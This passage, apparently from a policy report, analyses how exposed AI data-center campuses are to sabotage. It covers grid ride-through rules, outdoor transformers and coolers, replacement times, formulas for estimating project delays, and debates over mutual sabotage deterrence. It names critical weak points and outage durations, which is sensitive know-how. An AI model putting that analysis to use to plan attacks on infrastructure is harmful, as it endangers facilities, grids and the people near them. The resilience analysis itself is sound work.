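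Suppliers offer other combinations. *Siemens Energy's Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns that an unprotected training load might damage nearby generators. Siemens Energy sells equipment to prevent this damage. Fuel-cell plants use supercapacitors, which charge and discharge very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW of fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, almost 30 times the largest existing installation.

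### When many data centers leave together

A campus protects itself by disconnecting from an unstable grid, but many campuses disconnecting at once can make the grid less stable. During the Virginia fault of July 2024, about 60 data centers switched to backup power at once. The grid then had 1,500 MW too much generation, and PJM and the local utility had to reduce power plant output. Microgrid Knowledge dates the event to the summer of 2025, but Jensen and colleagues correctly date it to 2024.

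EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that data centers can react to a short disturbance faster than grid operators' procedures allow for. The planning studies in use had not predicted the losses, according to NERC (2026).

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when 3.8 GW of data centers in northern Virginia dropped off the grid, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). PJM later revised the figure to nearly 3.9 GW. A routine disturbance caused the drop, and PJM kept the grid stable. The smaller Texas grid might not have stayed stable. Its operator has found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 GW of data centers at once could cause cascading blackouts, according to Jensen and colleagues.

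### New rules for large loads

Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. *NERC's Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a review of the 2024 incident, followed by a September 2025 alert that recommended precautions to utilities. The utilities' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for this kind of customer.

In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It lists seven "Essential Actions", including better computer models of data centers, devices that record how the centers behave during faults, and tests at full load and no load before the centers open. Utilities had to report on their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. The tests could also help a campus owner by revealing a faulty changeover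 before an emergency.

In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Texas's ride-through rules took effect in August (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*). NERC's standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

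*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would apply to new sites from January 16, 2027, and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of computational load and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030.

Other countries have gone further in some respects. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) compared nine grid operators and found that five already had ride-through requirements. Some also limit how fast a data center may change its demand, to 60 MW a minute in Denmark and 10 MW a minute in Alberta, Canada. At Alberta's limit, the example campus would have to spread a 320 MW drop over 32 minutes. Batteries could do this with about 85 megawatt-hours of storage, 50 times as much as the islanded campus needed for the same drop.

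Ride-through rules still allow islanding. A campus can use its batteries during a short dip, return to normal demand when the voltage recovers, and separate only if the grid stays down. Some agreements for on-site power are more restrictive. By May 2026, Texas had approved two agreements that let a data center draw on an existing power plant next door, according to Holbrook and colleagues. If the grid operator calls for it, the plant must send its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center must cut its demand or switch to backup. A data center that relied on such a plant would need a second set of generators to keep running through a regional emergency.

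## Are power and cooling the hardest parts to protect, and how much delay would their loss cause?

Power and cooling equipment is the most exposed part of a campus, but other parts of an AI project are harder to protect. Chip factories take longer to replace, and a hostile state can target software and staff without an open military attack. If a campus provided a seventh of its developer's computing power, 13 months without electricity would delay the developer by about two months. A developer that could not work without that campus might be delayed by the full 13 months, though spare transformers could cut the delay to about three months.

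### How the parts compare

The replacement times for transformers and coolers in this table are the earlier estimates for a campus whose orders go to the front of the queue. The other entries are rough judgments.

| Part | Exposure | Ease of shielding | Time to replace | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Outdoors, in one or two yards | Moderate: concrete shelters | 13 to 15 months, or 3 with stored spares | Portable generators |
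| Outdoor coolers | Outdoors, over several hectares | Hard | 6 to 12 months for all of them | Rented chillers, for a small part |
| AI chips | Indoors | Moderate: stronger buildings | 6 months to 2 years | Chips at other sites |
| Chip factories | A few large sites, mostly in Taiwan | Hard | Several years | Almost none for the best chips |
| Network links | Long cables, mostly underground | Hard along a whole route | Hours to days | Other routes |
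| Software and models | Reachable through networks | Hard against a skilled state | Hours to days, from a clean copy | Copies at other sites |
| Staff | Homes, offices and travel | Hard | Months to years | Colleagues |

Chip factories are the weakest point overall. According to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the computing hardware that American buyers want, and makes it in Taiwan. RealClearWire's opinion article *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, was effectively sold out into 2026 even before war disrupted chipmakers' helium supply. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

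A campus owner can do almost nothing to protect a chip factory in Taiwan. Losing the factory would not stop the campus, because the chips already installed would keep running, but it would delay the developer later, when it needed more chips. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Beijing could look for ways to slow American progress if it decided that a breakthrough was near. Attacking Taiwan's factories would be one way, but it would probably start a much larger war.

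Software is hard to secure, although it is easy to restore. A developer with a clean copy of a model can load it at another site within hours, but it can't undo a theft and may not notice tampering. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim that it had. Even a false claim could make the US government reluctant to use the model for military work. Harris and Harris found major gaps in cyber and physical security at AI developers and describe insiders as a big problem. Putting concrete around a transformer doesn't address any of these threats.

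### Why power and cooling look hardest, and why they may not be

Transformers and coolers are unusual because they are both exposed and slow to replace. A network cable is exposed along its whole route, but a crew can usually splice it within a day or two. Chips can take a year or more to replace, but they are inside a building. The four large transformers stand in the open, and every chip on the campus depends on them.

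One argument against power and cooling being the hardest parts to protect is that spare transformers cost far less than spare chips. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data center's capital cost. Four spare transformers would add about 0.1% to the price of the example campus, while a second set of chips would add most of the price again. Transformers are hard to defend where they stand, but the owner can buy spares at little cost so that the project survives their loss. Coolers are harder to shield than transformers but easier to replace.

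In Carnegie Endowment's model, doubling the price of electricity would cost an American facility less than opening a year late. This partly explains why owners don't simply buy the protection. An owner in that position will pay for almost any measure unless it delays the opening. This favors shelters, which crews can build while the transformers are on order, over spares that a new site could use.

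### Idle chips and destroyed chips

Losing the transformers normally stops a campus's chips from working only until power and cooling return. Losing the coolant flow might also ruin some hardware, though probably not the processors. If an attack destroyed the chips themselves, restoring power and cooling would not bring back the lost computing power.

Chips lose value even when idle. If they have a useful life of five years, sitting idle for 13 months wastes 22% of it. But replacing them would cost about $24 billion at Epoch AI's rate, and the developer would have to find a manufacturer with spare capacity.

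The owner of a campus that has gone offline can also move its chips. At ten racks per truck, moving the example campus's 8,000 racks would take 800 truckloads, which is manageable over a few months. Finding a site with 800 MW of spare power and matching liquid cooling would be much harder. Moving a tenth of the racks, which would use 80 MW, is more realistic, and a developer might do that for its most important work.

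A rival might prefer cutting the power to attacking the computer halls because the owner would recover sooner. Cutting the power would kill fewer people than striking an occupied building, and a government could present it as a temporary measure. This makes it the more likely attack, which strengthens the case for protecting the transformers even though the chips would survive.

### A first estimate of the delay

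As a first approximation, the delay equals the share of useful computing lost multiplied by the length of the outage:

*delay* ≈ *share lost* × *length of outage*

Suppose a developer loses 20% of its computing for nine months. In that time it does 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 months' worth of work, so when the power returns it needs 1.8 months at its old speed to finish what it missed. The security chief Harris and Harris interviewed expected an outage of six months to a year. At a 20% loss, that would mean a delay of 1.2 to 2.4 months.

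The table applies the formula to an attack that destroys all four large transformers on a campus without on-site generation. One site would make up a seventh of OpenAI's Stargate program if all seven American sites were running and equally large.

| Replacement | Outage | Campus holds a seventh | Campus holds half | Campus holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spares in storage | 3 months | 0.4 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
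| Order at the front of the queue | 13 months | 1.9 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Ordinary order | 30 months | 4.3 months | 15 months | 30 months |

Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it causes a delay of at least six months. By this formula, a 13-month outage causes that much delay only if the campus holds at least 46% of the developer's useful computing. If the owner has spares in storage, one attack on the transformers can't cause a six-month delay, even if the developer has no other campus. The attacker would have to strike again after the repairs, or destroy the spares too.

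### Other sites, growth and the indispensable campus

The word "useful" in the formula matters because a developer can make up for lost research computing by using chips that normally serve customers, so its next model might not be late.

New capacity also shortens the delay. Suppose the developer's computing capacity doubles every year, and the outage does not slow construction of its other sites. After nine months it has about 1.7 times as much capacity as at the start, so it can do the missing 1.8 months of work in a little over one month.

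Growth matters even more in a long outage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that having ten times as much computing is worth a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold step is worth the same, a lasting loss of a share *s* puts a developer behind by about

log₁₀(1 / (1 − *s*)) × 12 to 24 months

This gives a delay of 1.2 to 2.3 months for a 20% loss and 3.6 to 7.2 months for a 50% loss, even if nobody ever repairs the damage. The simple formula gives six months for a 20% loss that lasts 30 months, so it probably overstates the effect of long outages on a fast-growing project. However, the one-to-two-year figure is a rule of thumb for comparing countries, and it isn't useful for estimating the delay to a developer that has lost everything.

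An attack on one campus can also slow the developer's growth elsewhere, because new campuses need the same large transformers as the damaged one. If the developer sends four of them to the damaged campus, where the chips are already waiting, part of the delay moves to a new site, which opens later. The developer should still do this, since idle chips are more expensive than an empty building.

The delay is longer when a training run depends on a single campus, because losing that campus stops the whole run, whatever share of the company's computing it holds. The developer must then wait for repairs or move the run. Suppose the run has 100 days left, and the developer can free up a site half as large within 30 days. The rest of the run would take 200 days there, so it would finish 130 days late, or a little over four months, compared with 13 months if the developer waited for repairs.

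Security requirements can make a campus indispensable. If a government insists that the most sensitive model stay inside one guarded site, the developer can't move the work to an ordinary data center when the power fails. Even a small second approved site would be worth far more to such a project than its computing capacity alone.

### A model of strikes on computing

The most detailed public estimate of what physical attacks could achieve is a 2026 computer model of strikes on AI chips and chip factories. It starts with the amount of effective computing that a country needs to reach a milestone, such as an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, or superintelligence. Effective computing counts better software as extra hardware, so if a new method halves the calculation needed to train an AI, the same chips count as twice as many.

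The model then combines three forecasts: how fast the world's supply of AI chips will grow, what share each country will have, and how fast software will improve. China's share of the world's computing starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, as the United States closes off some of the country's access to foreign chips. Software progress depends partly on computing, because researchers need chips for experiments, so a strike slows AI progress both by reducing the available computing and by slowing software improvement.

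| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50% to 90% of existing computing | Little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | Leading chip and packaging factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Data centers and factories together | Similar peak, but late attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new computing every month | Longest delay |

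Destroying existing data centers achieves so little because computing is forecast to grow by more each year than the year before, so most of the chips a project will eventually use don't exist yet. Overall, delays range from roughly one to five years, but no scenario delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year of development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program.

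A government could offset much of the damage by pooling the computing that survives. In the model, the government gives 90% of this to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research and none for customers. If that developer had 25% of the country's computing before an attack that destroyed 70% of the total, pooling would leave it with 0.9 × 30% = 27% of the original total, slightly more than before. In the model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from the medium attack, and after some of the smaller attacks the leading developer ends up ahead of its original schedule.

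These results depend on the country's determination to keep building. In the model, funding for new data centers continues during the attacks, but private investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for them, in which case governments would have to. The larger delays would also require dozens of successful strikes on a nuclear-armed country's territory, which is an enormous military operation.

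For power and cooling, the model's main limitation is that it covers destroyed chips but not lost electricity. If destroying half of the existing chips barely delays a project, idling the same chips for a year by cutting their power would seem to delay it even less.

But an attack on electrical equipment could also slow the growth that makes the model's defenders so resilient. The estimate of 13 months assumes that a damaged campus goes to the front of the queue, which isn't possible for ten campuses at once. Suppose ten campuses each lose four large transformers, and factories can supply two a month once the first replacements are ready. The first campus would have its four after two months of deliveries and the last after 20. The last campus would therefore be without power for 18 months longer than the first, or about 31 months in all, and every new site in the country would be waiting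 behind it. There seems to be no public model of such an attack. Nobody has shown how many transformers the factories could supply in an emergency, or how much work companies could move to sites with power. The delay could be weeks or more than a year.

### Does protection defeat sabotage, or provoke it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state should not try to protect its AI projects against all of this. They argue that heavy hardening would take time, reduce competitiveness, and could be an escalation. In their view, a state that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions, and rivals could then justify stronger measures.

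Hendrycks and Khoja note that a state under threat would have to spend money on defense even if nobody attacked it, which would leave less for research. This argument is much weaker for shelters and spares than for caverns. Four shelters, at the high estimate of $120 million, and four spare transformers, at $40 million, would together cost less than 0.5% of a $35 billion campus, so buying them would barely reduce the money left for research.

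Their worry about provocation deserves more weight, but it also depends on the kind of protection. American utilities built walls around substations after gunmen attacked the one at Metcalf, and no foreign government had reason to see those walls as a bid for world dominance. A government could apply one published standard to AI campuses, hospitals and the wider grid. Secret underground sites would give rivals more reason to worry. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have got, and hidden sites would make this worse. A concrete shelter hides very little, because rivals can still use satellite images to count the coolers and estimate the size of the campus.

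Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would succeed against a determined state. The state could rebuild a destroyed data center, move training to another site, spread it over many sites, or put it somewhere hard to hit. Instead of accepting vulnerability, they write, the United States could harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky. The secrecy is probably the riskiest part, and the United States could harden its projects without it.

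RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has published several criticisms of MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state loses about as much by stopping an AI project voluntarily as by having a rival wreck it. So a threat of sabotage may give the state little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push the state toward less dangerous methods, even if it keeps developing AI.

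The RAND critics also question whether anyone could carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recalls their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That argument is convincing if the computing is spread over hundreds of sites, but much less so if one developer depends on one campus and four transformers. Owners can therefore make the threat less credible each time they make another site able to take over the work.

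*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more troubling objection. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Shelters and nets push in this direction because they stop small, deniable attacks better than large ones. A frightened government might then give up or launch missiles.

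For a rival outside missile range or unwilling to risk nuclear war, giving up seems more likely. Delaney notes that China apparently can't launch a long-range missile at the United States that Washington would know was non-nuclear. That should make Chinese leaders very reluctant to fire one at a substation in Texas. But they might accept the risk if they expected the United States to dominate them permanently, and building shelters at a campus wouldn't change that.

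Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: make them unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Walls and spare equipment are therefore most useful against small covert attacks, since they can help even when the attacker is unknown. Walls can't stop missiles, but the threat of retaliation can deter a rival from launching them.

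RAND's later proposals put this kind of resilience ahead of winning the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whether advanced AI arrives quickly or slowly. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. His plan also calls for dispersal, concealment, hardening and extra capacity, but concealment would make the promises harder to trust because neither government could see the other's hidden sites.

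Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it then attacks effectively enough to cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. These are personal judgments, but engineers could lower the chance of an effective attack. If spare transformers keep an outage to three months, attacks on power alone would rarely cause a six-month delay, and China would have to rely on other methods, such as cyberattacks or attacks on researchers.

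### A two-year race and a ten-year race

The value of each kind of protection depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields.

If protection takes nine months to put in place, it covers 15 of the 24 months in a two-year race, or 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other measures. The first three times listed are rough estimates for an existing American campus. The time for caverns is the midpoint of the estimated two-to-four-year delay, and the time for a second grid line includes only the wait for the utility to process the request.

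| Protection | Time needed | Covered in a two-year race | Covered in a ten-year race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to move training to existing sites | 6 months | 75% | 95% |
| Concrete shelters | 9 months | 63% | 93% |
| Fuel tanks and reserved portable generators | 12 months | 50% | 90% |
| Spare transformers, priority order | 13 months | 46% | 89% |
| Spare transformers, ordinary order | 30 months | 0% | 75% |
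| New caverns | 36 months | 0% | 70% |
| Second grid line | Over 55 months | 0% | Under 54% |

A rival has the strongest reason to attack near the end of a race, so measures that are ready within a year would cover most of the dangerous period even in a two-year race. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection about time therefore holds against burial and new grid lines on a short timeline, but not against shelters or plans to move the work. Spare transformers are a close case, because a developer that orders them normally will get them after the race is over. To have them in time, it would need government priority or would have to hold back units meant for new sites.

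Short delays also matter more when rivals are close. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States in AI. A three-month outage at an indispensable American campus would halve that lead, and a 13-month outage would put the United States well behind. For a state without a strong AI program, such as Russia, a few months' delay to the United States would be worth much less unless it could use the time to negotiate.

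Ten years is enough time to dig caverns, agree on standard transformers and build chip factories outside Taiwan, but it also gives an attacker time to improve its weapons and attack again. An indispensable campus with one three-month outage a year would lose a quarter of its computing, no matter how many spare transformers its owner had in storage.
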